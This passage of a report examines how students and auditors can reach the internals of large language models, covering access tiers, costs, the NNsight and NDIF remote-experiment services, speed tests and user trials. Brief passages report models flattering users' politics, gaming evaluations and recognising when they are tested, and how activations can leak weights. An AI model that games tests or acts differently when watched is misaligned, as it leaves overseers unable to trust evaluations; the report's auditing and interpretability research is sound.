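| Fine-tune the model | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Read activations (logit lens, probes, sparse autoencoders) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Change activations (patching, steering) | no | no | yes | yes |
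| Keep a copy of the model | no | no | no | yes |

Casper and colleagues use political flattery to illustrate the difference between seeing only a model's inputs and outputs and also seeing its activations. An auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics can look for flattery in those answers, but finding none in a thousand examples doesn't rule it out in a later one. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics to base the flattery on.

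The test can be inconclusive. A simple probe can fail because the model stores the information in a form the probe doesn't pick up. And a capable model probably does represent the politics of a user who has just stated them. If so, the auditor has to change that information inside the model and see whether the answers change. This kind of intervention is the operation furthest from what current interfaces allow.

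*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit and lists some of its advantages. It works on any kind of model, and its results show how the system would behave in practice, which an analysis of activations can't guarantee. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access, so the disagreement over access is smaller than the titles suggest. Prompts can often show whether a model behaves badly, but interpretability students want to know why it does, and black-box access isn't enough for that.

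### Why developers refuse, and whether the reply works

Competition and safety are two of the main reasons developers limit outside access, and OpenAI cited both in 2023 when it withheld the size and design of GPT-4. Developers worry that outsiders will learn trade secrets, steal the model, or use it to cause harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone at the company has to set up the safeguards and supervise the visitors, and the people who could do that are busy.

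Access to activations can reveal a model's weights, so running outsiders' experiments on the developer's servers, the usual proposal for protecting the weights, may not be enough. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y = Wx. If x has d numbers, anyone who collects d sufficiently different examples of x, along with the matching y, can solve for W with ordinary linear algebra. In Llama-3.1-70B, d is 8,192, about the number of tokens in a long magazine article, and every token supplies an example. Bucknall and Trager make the general point that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights without much difficulty.

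Token probabilities leak less, but they still expose some of a model's design. The model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from a list of only d numbers, so the scores can vary in only d independent directions. Counting those directions gives d, which developers keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 research that used log probabilities to recover details of this kind.

The security of a remote experiment depends largely on what the server sends back. In the Colosseum experiment, the server could copy the activation from "Tower" to "um" and return one word, "Paris", without showing the student the activation's 8,192 numbers. Bucknall and Trager note that the same holds for other methods, since a researcher can switch off part of a model without knowing its original values, or train a probe without viewing the activations it learns from. One of their interviewees thought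 a service could map where a model stores information without showing exact numbers. Another replied that any such service would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make an interface that gives outsiders access to a model comprehensive, flexible and secure at once. They describe a variant in which outsiders write and debug code with full access to a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. As precedents from other fields, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors, who see confidential accounts under contract. They suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies keep hiring researchers from one another.

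NDIF is the closest thing to a working example. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it partly in response to Bucknall and Trager, and they call it "technically feasible" for companies to support the same system while keeping their weights secret. They have an interest in that conclusion, and one of them, Bau, also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues. Remote experiments are known to work. By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon that let its staff inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code the researcher writes, which a company would be unlikely to offer outsiders. NDIF instead accepts a description of the experiment and keeps users from interfering with one another.

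NDIF has had little opportunity to show that it can keep weights secret, because it hosts open-weight models that nobody has much reason to steal. Its library also lets users save any value computed during a run, which a company would have to restrict. The claim of feasibility is plausible for experiments that return a word or a score. It is much weaker for training a sparse autoencoder, which uses very large numbers of activations, unless the training also runs on the developer's systems.

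### Whether outsiders have seen inside a closed frontier model

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no public case in which a developer had given outside auditors more than black-box access and limited documents. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators still often worked from outputs alone, sometimes with the model's reasoning added. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the direction for test awareness in the same model and subtracted it.

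*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives examples of deeper access: tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the UK institute and its US counterpart, and pilot projects with the non-profit evaluators Apollo and METR. Deeper access can mean, for example, access to source code, logs, or a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so these cases don't establish that anyone outside a developer has read or changed the activations of a closed frontier model. Access in general remains at the developer's discretion.

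*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that Meta ran a structured-access programme for OPT-175B, a 2022 language model with 175 billion weights. Academics and people in government and civil society could apply. Meta had built the model for research, so it had less to lose by opening it up than a company whose revenue depends on its model.

Regulation has so far done little to change this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and place full white-box access in the code's most ambitious category, "more innovative" practice, which goes a step beyond the state of the art. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also calls for shared access tiers and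 argues that security concerns should not block safety-critical tests.

Both proposals are mainly about evaluation, and students would benefit only indirectly. The safeguards would also suit students poorly. A secure room at the developer's office is of little use to someone in another country, and Bucknall and Trager warn that confidentiality terms could limit what researchers publish, which would seriously hurt anyone who needs a paper to get a first job. Outsiders can also get access by joining the company temporarily. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included work on sparse autoencoders from its Fellows Program.

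### What the laboratories release instead

The largest model whose internals outsiders can study freely is still Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model, released in 2025, has 117 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 is more restrictive, but its best-known condition applies only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Students must still request access from Meta, even if they use a shared service such as NDIF, which only runs experiments for users whom the model's provider has authorised.

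The models that come with interpretability tools are much smaller than frontier-scale ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so newcomers didn't have to train their own. It covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights and selected layers of the 27-billion version. A second release in December 2025 covered the Gemma 3 family, again up to 27 billion weights, which is about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has.

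The gap is wider for Anthropic's circuit tracing, a method that breaks a model's computation into features and graphs which ones influenced the answer. Anthropic's researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model. The open-source version, released to outsiders in May 2025, started with two much simpler open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, which have 1 and 2 billion weights.

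Developers also run programmes that give researchers access to their closed models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares ten programmes that were open to academics in September 2026, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Six of the ten give credits, two give seats (user accounts), one gives computing time and one gives a mixture. Half accept only certain kinds of institution, which may shut out people learning on their own. Credits pay for more prompts and answers, so they make behavioural studies cheaper but don't give access to the models' internals.

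Even an award of this sort may not be usable straight away. Lavinda described her own case in detail, a workspace with 25 seats for a scientific team at a US university. The university's policy required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data, received an automatic ticket, and had no substantive answer 18 days later. A single case can't show how common such delays are, but in at least eight of the ten programmes the published terms gave no clear path from award to intended use without further action by the institution.

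The awards on Lavinda's list that are most useful for interpretability may be those least connected to closed models. The NAIRR Pilot, a US public programme, allocates computing time, and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI gives its researchers Google Cloud credits. Either could provide the GPUs needed to run an open-weight model and read its activations.

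## Cost calculations and speed tests: running a large model alone or on a shared service

A grant of computing time lets a student study a large open-weight model only if the model's weights fit in the memory of the GPUs the grant pays for. The student can check this with some multiplication before renting a machine.

### How much memory a model needs

Open models often come with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each, so every billion weights needs 2 gigabytes and Llama-3.1-405B needs about 810. Rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits cuts the total to a half or a quarter. The table gives the same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, R1 (a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025) and two of the largest open releases of autumn 2026.

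| Model | Weights (billions) | GB at 16 bits | GB at 8 bits | GB at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 | 810 | 405 | 203 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. Llama-3.1-405B fits on that server at 16 bits per parameter. DeepSeek-R1 is too big at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it fits and takes up about 60 percent of the memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big even at 4 bits.

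These figures cover only the weights. A run also needs memory for activations and for the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is the same size as K3.1 Pro. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts it at 1.4 terabytes before this overhead. Ten H200s would hold the weights with about 10 gigabytes to spare. Raymond (2026) estimates in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開* that running the model at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 H200s, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen, or very roughly a million dollars.

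Rounding also limits what experiments can establish, because a patching result from a 4-bit copy is about that copy, which behaves much like the original but isn't identical to it.

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only some of its blocks of weights for each token. It has 896 blocks and uses 16 at a time. About 104 billion weights are active for any one token, under 4 percent of the total. But the next token may need a different 16 blocks, so all 2.8 trillion weights have to stay in memory, and someone who rents a machine for K3 pays mainly for that memory.

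An experiment is harder to write when the model doesn't fit on one server. Engineers can put successive layers on different machines or split each layer across GPUs, and large models usually need both. A student who wants to overwrite layer 20 then has to know which machine holds it, and the numbers to be overwritten may themselves be split across several GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly blamed this engineering barrier for the small models in the papers they counted.

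### What the hardware costs, and what academics have

The cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 (an older GPU with 80 gigabytes) and $5.40 for an H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those rates:

- Llama-3.1-70B at 16 bits, on two H100s, costs $9 an hour.
- Llama-3.1-405B at 16 bits, on eight H200s, costs about $43 an hour.
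- Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, on sixteen H200s, costs about $86 an hour, or $62,000 for a month of continuous use.

Some suppliers charge less than Nebius. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, put the market rate for an H100 at close to $3 an hour in August, up from just under $2 in January. Prices normally fall as chips age, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H200 rents had risen 160 percent since January and that even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. A student with a fixed grant could buy fewer hours in the autumn than at the start of the year.

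The calculation itself is cheap. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post that introduces a tool for large models, reports that testing three lie-detecting probes on 371 samples of text took 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, using sixteen H100s. That comes to about $5 at Nebius's price, not counting the time to load the model. Renting is expensive for a beginner because the student also pays for the rest of the day, when the GPUs hold the weights and do nothing while the student reads the output, looks for a bug or decides what to try next.

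Few academics rent computing hardware. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. About 60 percent of the respondents were doctoral students, and 85 percent of all respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They relied on their institution's machines, which made financial sense because a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

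The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use 8 to 16. Four A100s have 320 gigabytes in total, which the memory table shows is enough for Llama-3.1-70B at 16 bits. Eight have 640, enough for Llama-3.1-405B only if it is rounded to 8 bits. Sixteen have 1,280, still too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, and 41 percent of respondents could not combine several machines anyway. Many groups had less than the typical respondent. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer cards. Those cards have 96 gigabytes in total, so they could hold Llama-3.1-70B only in compressed form.

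Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. Access varied widely between countries. A respondent in Oman called GPUs hard to find in the Middle East, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

The survey's fifty respondents, recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, are not a representative sample, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey is also more than two years old. On the other hand, it covers only people who already have a place in academic AI research. A self-taught student or a philosophy postgraduate probably has considerably fewer than four GPUs.

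### Why activations are costly to move

If a student can't bring the model to their own machine, one alternative is to run it elsewhere and send back the activations. The size of the data makes this slow. At each of its 126 layers, Llama-3.1-405B holds 16,384 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number, that is

126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes

or about 4 megabytes per token. The token itself is a few characters of text, so the record of the residual stream is around a million times larger than the word it describes. The total leaves out the attention heads and neurons, which would add more.

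The activations for a batch of 32 prompts as long as the John and Mary sentences (15 tokens each) take up 2 gigabytes, which takes 33 seconds to transfer at 60 megabytes a second. Training a sparse autoencoder requires far more data. The activations of a single layer over a billion tokens fill about 33 terabytes, which would take more than six days to send over the same connection.

The researcher usually wants only a small result, such as the word "Paris" or one logit difference per prompt. Sending the experiment to the model and returning only that result avoids nearly all of the data transfer.

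### How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment

PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, that runs whenever a chosen part of the network runs. Hooks work well on a small model, but the experiment has to run on the machine that holds the weights, and the programmer has to install and remove each hook.

NNsight separates the two. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, in which setting three neurons to a high value makes the model continue "The truth is the" with the opposite of what it would normally say, for example "lie". A slightly shortened version looks like this:

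```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

llm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")

with llm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    llm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    top = llm.lm_head.output[0, -1].argmax(dim=-1).save()

print(llm.tokenizer.decode(top))
```

The long line in the middle finds layer 16, takes the neurons of its multilayer perceptron at the last token (`-1`), and sets three of them to 10. The line below it finds the token with the highest score after the last layer. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the program runs as follows:

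1. `LanguageModel` downloads a skeleton of the model, which gives the names and sizes of its parts but no weights. For a restricted model, the provider's access check happens here.
2. Inside the `with` block nothing runs yet. NNsight gives the program placeholders for the model's inputs and outputs and records what the program does to them.
3. At the end of the block, the recording becomes an intervention graph, a map of the user's operations and of the points where they connect to the model.
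4. Because of `remote=True`, NNsight writes the graph out as text and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already loaded.
5. NDIF runs the model on the prompt and carries out the user's operations at the right moments. It deletes each intermediate value once no later step needs it.
6. Only values marked `.save()` return to the user's computer. Here that is a single number, which identifies the predicted token.

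The graph connects to the model through getters and setters. A getter passes a value from the model's computation to one of the user's operations, and a setter puts a value from the user's side into the model. In the Colosseum experiment, a getter reads the activation at "Tower" and a setter writes it at "um".

More formally, let V be the values the model computes and A the operations it performs, and let V′ and A′ be the values and operations the user adds. Getters are links from V to A′, and setters are links from V′ to A. The combined graph must contain no loops, so a value read at layer 20 can't change layer 5 during the same run, since layer 20 depends on layer 5. Copying within a layer or to a later one is fine. Copying backwards takes two runs, which NNsight can bundle into a single request, called a session, so that the activation never leaves the server.

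Patching often takes only one run. In the paper's example, the Colosseum prompt and a matching one about the Louvre go through Llama-3.1-8B as one batch. The program replaces the Louvre's activation at layer 5 with the Colosseum's, and the model then outputs Rome as the Louvre's location.

When a model is too large for one GPU, NDIF divides the weights across several and sends the whole graph to each of them. If a user's operation needs a complete list of activations, NDIF assembles the pieces, applies the operation and divides the result again. The user doesn't have to write code for any of this. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing an experiment on a small model locally and then sending the same code to a large one. A beginner can also use NNsight to run the experiment on dummy values with the right shapes but no content, which catches many mistakes without using a GPU.

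Picking the highest-scoring token on the server, as the version above does, reduces network traffic. The paper's version of the example sends the model's entire output, with a score for every token in the vocabulary, to the user's machine and picks the token there. The difference is negligible for a four-word prompt but would matter for a thousand long documents.

### Cluster time, Petals and Garçon

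An ordinary university cluster gives a researcher whole machines for a limited time. The researcher installs the software, loads the weights and has sole use of the GPUs until the job ends. If ten students want to patch Llama-3.1-70B, the cluster may have to hold ten copies of it.

NDIF keeps one copy of the model and lets users take turns. Each user's changes exist only in their graph, so the next run starts from the unmodified model. Sharing saves more as models get larger. Sixteen H200s, enough for a 4-bit Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost around $757,000 to rent for a year at Nebius's price. One research group could hardly justify that, but a national facility plausibly could. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports that the US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF. The service uses supercomputers at NCSA,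 a centre at the University of Illinois.

The shared service is free, but users need an account and a US affiliation or collaborator. NNsight itself is available worldwide to anyone with their own hardware. A European pilot has tested a similar service.

In Petals, volunteers each load a few of the model's layers onto their own GPUs, and a prompt passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. No institution has to pay for a cluster. But the user's operations run on the user's machine, so the activations have to travel there and back for every intervention. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens on Llama-3.1-70B, one layer's activations take up about 8 megabytes in each direction. The round trip takes about a quarter of a second on a 60-megabyte-per-second connection, and a sweep repeats it for every layer and token.

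Anthropic's Garçon runs the researcher's code next to the model, but because it accepts any code, two people can't safely share a copy of the model. A company with its own cluster can afford a copy for each researcher, but a public service for students can't, at least not for a model that fills sixteen GPUs.

### The speed tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long it takes to load a model and to patch one batch of 32 John and Mary sentences. They first tested four libraries (NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit) on one machine with four H100s. The models were GPT2-XL, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 1.5 to 8.5 billion weights.

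On the two larger models, all four libraries took nearly the same time to patch a batch. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model (21 seconds against 5 or 6 for Llama-3.1-8B), probably because it converts every model to a standard format. The team calls the slow loading the one exception, but in its results TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL (0.21 seconds against 0.07). Neither delay matters much to someone learning on a small model. The team advises choosing a library for its features and ease of use.

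The next test compared running a model on that machine with running it through NDIF. It used versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The table gives times in seconds for five of the eight sizes, plus a separate measurement on Llama-3.1-70B. The last column, calculated from the others, divides the loading time that NDIF saves by the extra time it takes for each patch.

| Model | Load, own machine | Patch, own machine | Set up, NDIF | Patch, NDIF | Batches until own machine catches up (approx.) |
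|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| OPT-30B | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 110 |

According to the paper, remote runs on NDIF are faster than local runs for models of about 3 billion weights and up. Adding the loading and patching times for a single batch puts the crossover lower, between 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. NDIF is faster above the crossover only because it doesn't have to load the model. The patch itself took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer through NDIF at every model size, because the request and the result have to travel over a network.

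The answer depends on how many patches the student needs. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so a full sweep over 15 tokens requires 1,200 patched batches. At the measured speeds, that would take about 41 minutes on the student's own machine and 47 through NDIF. The gap of roughly six minutes might shrink if the student bundled the runs into a session, and it is far shorter than the two or three days that some of Khandelwal's respondents waited for a GPU.

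To compare NDIF with Petals, the team installed private copies of both on one server with a single 48-gigabyte workstation GPU, connected to the user over a network of about 60 megabytes a second. The two ran at about the same speed on plain text prediction, but NDIF was much faster on patching because it computed the logit difference on the server and returned only that.

This test supports the argument about moving activations, but it doesn't show how either system performs in normal use. A real Petals swarm is spread over many volunteers' home connections, which would probably make it slower still. The test also ran on one server, so it didn't use Petals' main advantage, which is running a model that no single participant can hold.

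### What the tests leave out

The largest model with a published time is Llama-3.1-70B, which fits on two H100s. The case for a shared service is strongest for much larger models, but the paper gives no timings for Llama-3.1-405B, even though the team ran a pilot programme with it. The tests also don't include a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights.

The team ran one test of queueing, simulating between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU at the same time, each requesting one layer's output on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. Because the server handled requests one after another, the median wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. A class of thirty could tolerate these waits if every request were that small, but a student who sent a 47-minute sweep as a single session would delay everyone behind them in the queue. The team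 planned to combine several users' requests into one run.

The comparison with a cluster also leaves out time spent in the cluster's own queue, and counting it would favour NDIF. Failures favour local hardware, because a student can restart their own GPU but has to wait for someone else to repair a remote service that their coursework depends on.

Training is the biggest omission. The paper includes sample code for training a probe on Llama-3.1-405B remotely, but no timings for it. A service that runs finished models also doesn't help much with questions about how a model learned something, which require training models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long that takes on academic hardware. With careful tuning, four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B in 18 days, down from 41 with default settings. Pythia-6.9B would need 77 days on eight A100s, or almost five years on four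 of the consumer cards in that professor's desktop. However shared services develop, most university groups will therefore be limited to training experiments on models of around a billion weights or fewer.

The prompts were also short. Much of the behaviour that laboratories now want to explain appears over thousands of tokens of written reasoning, and patching 15-token sentences gives little evidence of how well a service would handle text that long.

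### Changes to the software since the paper

NNsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the project page for a later version, the library now runs the code inside the `with` block directly in a separate thread. When the code reads a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it, then receives the real numbers instead of a placeholder. This makes the code behave more like ordinary Python.

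It also introduces new kinds of errors. Code must access layers in the order the model runs them, so reading layer 5 and then layer 2 fails. Lines placed after an open-ended loop over generated tokens never run. NDIF warns about both problems on the page and offers documentation written for AI coding assistants, through which many newcomers may now first encounter the library.

The redesign also matters for security, because the paper's argument that strangers can safely share one model depends on users sending a graph of known operations. The closer a shared service gets to running users' own code, the more it needs other safeguards.

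*vLLM-Lens* extends vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently, so that users can read and steer activations. Its developers tested its speed by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B on one GPU while recording one layer's activations. It was 8 times faster than the standard Hugging Face library, 11 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight (release 0.6.3) and 45 times faster than TransformerLens.

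They ran the tests on the cluster for which they had tuned their own tool, and they didn't test NDIF's remote service. They also say that a version of NNsight then in development matched their tool's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The four-library test in the 2024 paper, which found nearly equal results, measured one short patch. Differences between tools are much larger when generating long answers.

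More important for frontier-scale work, *vLLM-Lens* reports results on models that fill several servers:

| Model | Weights (billions) | H100s used | Time for the lie-detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

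The Kimi K2.5 in this test must have been a compressed copy, because at 16 bits it would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The developers justify using a model this large by citing Read and colleagues (2026), who found evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and awareness of being evaluated in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. Students therefore have some reason to want access to the largest open models, at least for studying how models behave when tested.

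*vLLM-Lens* works only on the residual stream, so it suits probes and steering. A student who wants to trace a circuit through individual attention heads would need NNsight or TransformerLens, or would have to extend the tool. Users also have to find their own GPUs.

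## User trials of shared services and low-code tools

A few small trials provide some evidence, which speed tests can't, on whether researchers would do their everyday work on a shared service and whether people who don't program could use one at all.

### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial to find out whether Europe could run its own version of NDIF, which is limited to users with US ties. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany installed NDIF's software on a local server and invited researchers to use it from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The group ran the trial within a master's programme, with advice from the NDIF team.

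The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Three models shared them for most of the trial. The last column gives the size of each model's weights at 16 bits.

| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs | GPU memory (GB) | Size of weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 | 1 | 48 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 2 | 96 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 | 5 | 240 | 141 |

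The two DeepSeek models are versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, which is nearly ten times the size of the larger one. Two models could not share a GPU, so the others could not use any memory that one left free. GPT-2 small took up a whole GPU but needed about half a percent of its memory. Together, the models' weights would fill about 41 percent of the server's memory, although activations need some of the rest. The team worked out each allocation by trial and error, which would become impractical with many models.

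Twenty-nine people applied, and the team picked 16, from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. It favoured experiments that the server could handle, and it chose participants for their need for heavy computation and their expertise in interpretability, so the trial provides almost no evidence about beginners. The participants received a notebook on setting up access and two worked examples, one on gender bias in a model's answers and one on neurons linked to protective instincts.

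Requests were sparse in mid-May but passed 700 in a single day in the final week. Heithoff and colleagues attribute the rise to growing familiarity with the service, but the approaching end of the trial could explain it just as well. A single patching sweep can also generate hundreds of requests, so those on the busiest day may have come from only one or two people.

Participants used activation patching and the logit lens most, mainly on GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model. They used the 70-billion-parameter model only occasionally, even though the service made it easy to run. This fits the earlier evidence that hardware is only one reason researchers choose small models. Some participants asked for recent compact models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and others asked for larger ones.

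On average, respondents rated the system's ease of use and the onboarding 4.2 out of 5, and its intuitiveness 4.0. About half estimated that the service saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 percent, and one person estimated more than 50 percent.

However, few people seem to have answered. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge the low response but don't give a number. They report that 83.3 percent of participants had partly integrated the service into their research, which isn't possible with 16 respondents. All the published percentages are consistent with six respondents. If only six people responded, the ratings leave out most of the participants, possibly including any who gave up.

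The faults were serious enough to matter in a course. Downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes, a delay that running experiments next to the model is supposed to avoid. The service did not support training sparse autoencoders remotely, although many applicants had planned to work with them. Runs broke off, models froze, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed. Users asked for automatic retries and better handling of lost connections.

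The team also tried the software on a university computing cluster in Erlangen, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Switching from Nvidia to AMD took only minor changes. The cluster's rules were a bigger obstacle. They prohibited Docker, the packaging software NDIF relies on, because it requires administrator rights. They also ended every job after a fixed time, while a shared service has to run continuously. A university that already owns a large cluster may therefore need separate machines to offer something like NDIF.

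Every respondent gave the top score to the idea that tools requiring little or no code could help students and non-technical colleagues get started. Some also worried that hiding the details would make results harder to reproduce and interpret. The respondents were experts predicting what would help other people, and the trial did not test their prediction.

### What NDIF reports about its own use

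NDIF does not seem to have published a trial of this kind, so most of the evidence about its use comes from its website. In June 2026, NDIF listed one server with eight H200s and six servers with four 48-gigabyte A40s each, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory.

The site featured four models. It marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", or ready for immediate use, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", or available on demand. So the largest featured model that a student could expect to find already loaded had 70 billion weights.

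Memory is the likely reason. The H200 server can hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or R1 at 8 bits, but not both at once. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to be spread over several servers and would take up about 60 percent of the shared memory.

NDIF also reported more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its Discord community. It runs a training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges. On a page from April 2026, NDIF cited more than 100 universities and laboratories but did not define how they were involved.

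None of these figures measures how many people use the shared service. Researchers can run NNsight on their own machines, so the total may include papers that involved no remote experiments. The June page gave no numbers for active users, waiting times or failed runs. It also didn't show how many of the papers studied a model larger than 70 billion weights, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether the service has widened access to frontier-scale models.

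### Visual explainers

NNsight still requires Python. Interfaces that don't require it have mostly served auditors and safety researchers, according to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), and some have been tested only by specialists. For example, all five people in the pilot evaluation for *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) were doctoral students who already knew the method.

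A beginner is more likely to start with a visual explainer, a web page that shows how a transformer turns text into a prediction. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one that had attracted more than 490,000 users. It downloads GPT-2 small and runs it in the visitor's browser. Visitors can type a sentence, follow each token through the layers, see the arithmetic inside an attention head, and change the settings that determine how the model picks its next word. They can't change the model's activations, so they can't do a patching experiment.

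Cho and colleagues recruited 90 people online who knew little about generative AI and randomly assigned them to Transformer Explainer, a popular blog post or a popular video series. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question closed-book quiz. The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3 percent of questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated its own understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored no better than the blog group.

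The result is encouraging, with some reservations. The team that built the tool also designed the quiz, and it excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, partly based on attention checks that differed between the groups. Participants took the quiz straight after studying, so it didn't measure how much they would remember later. Someone could also answer all the questions, such as why a model has several attention heads, without knowing how to find out what a particular head does.

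An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Lincroft and colleagues discuss, is less favourable to interactive teaching. Interactive articles improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on the topic of language models fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial.

### Workbench and PatchLens

Workbench is NDIF's web application for running experiments on its models. NDIF (2025) opened it to the public in October 2025 and advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion weights without writing code. A conference poster, *NDIF*, says it is for quick exploration and teaching. Users choose a model, type a prompt and see the logit lens as a heatmap of layers and tokens. The code on GitHub (2026) also includes activation patching.

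In a Workbench exercise from Northeastern University's *Week 1* notes, students enter three French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word for "cloud", and look at which layers show English words before the Chinese answer appears. Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that English words appear before the Chinese answer, which seems to suggest that the model translates through English.

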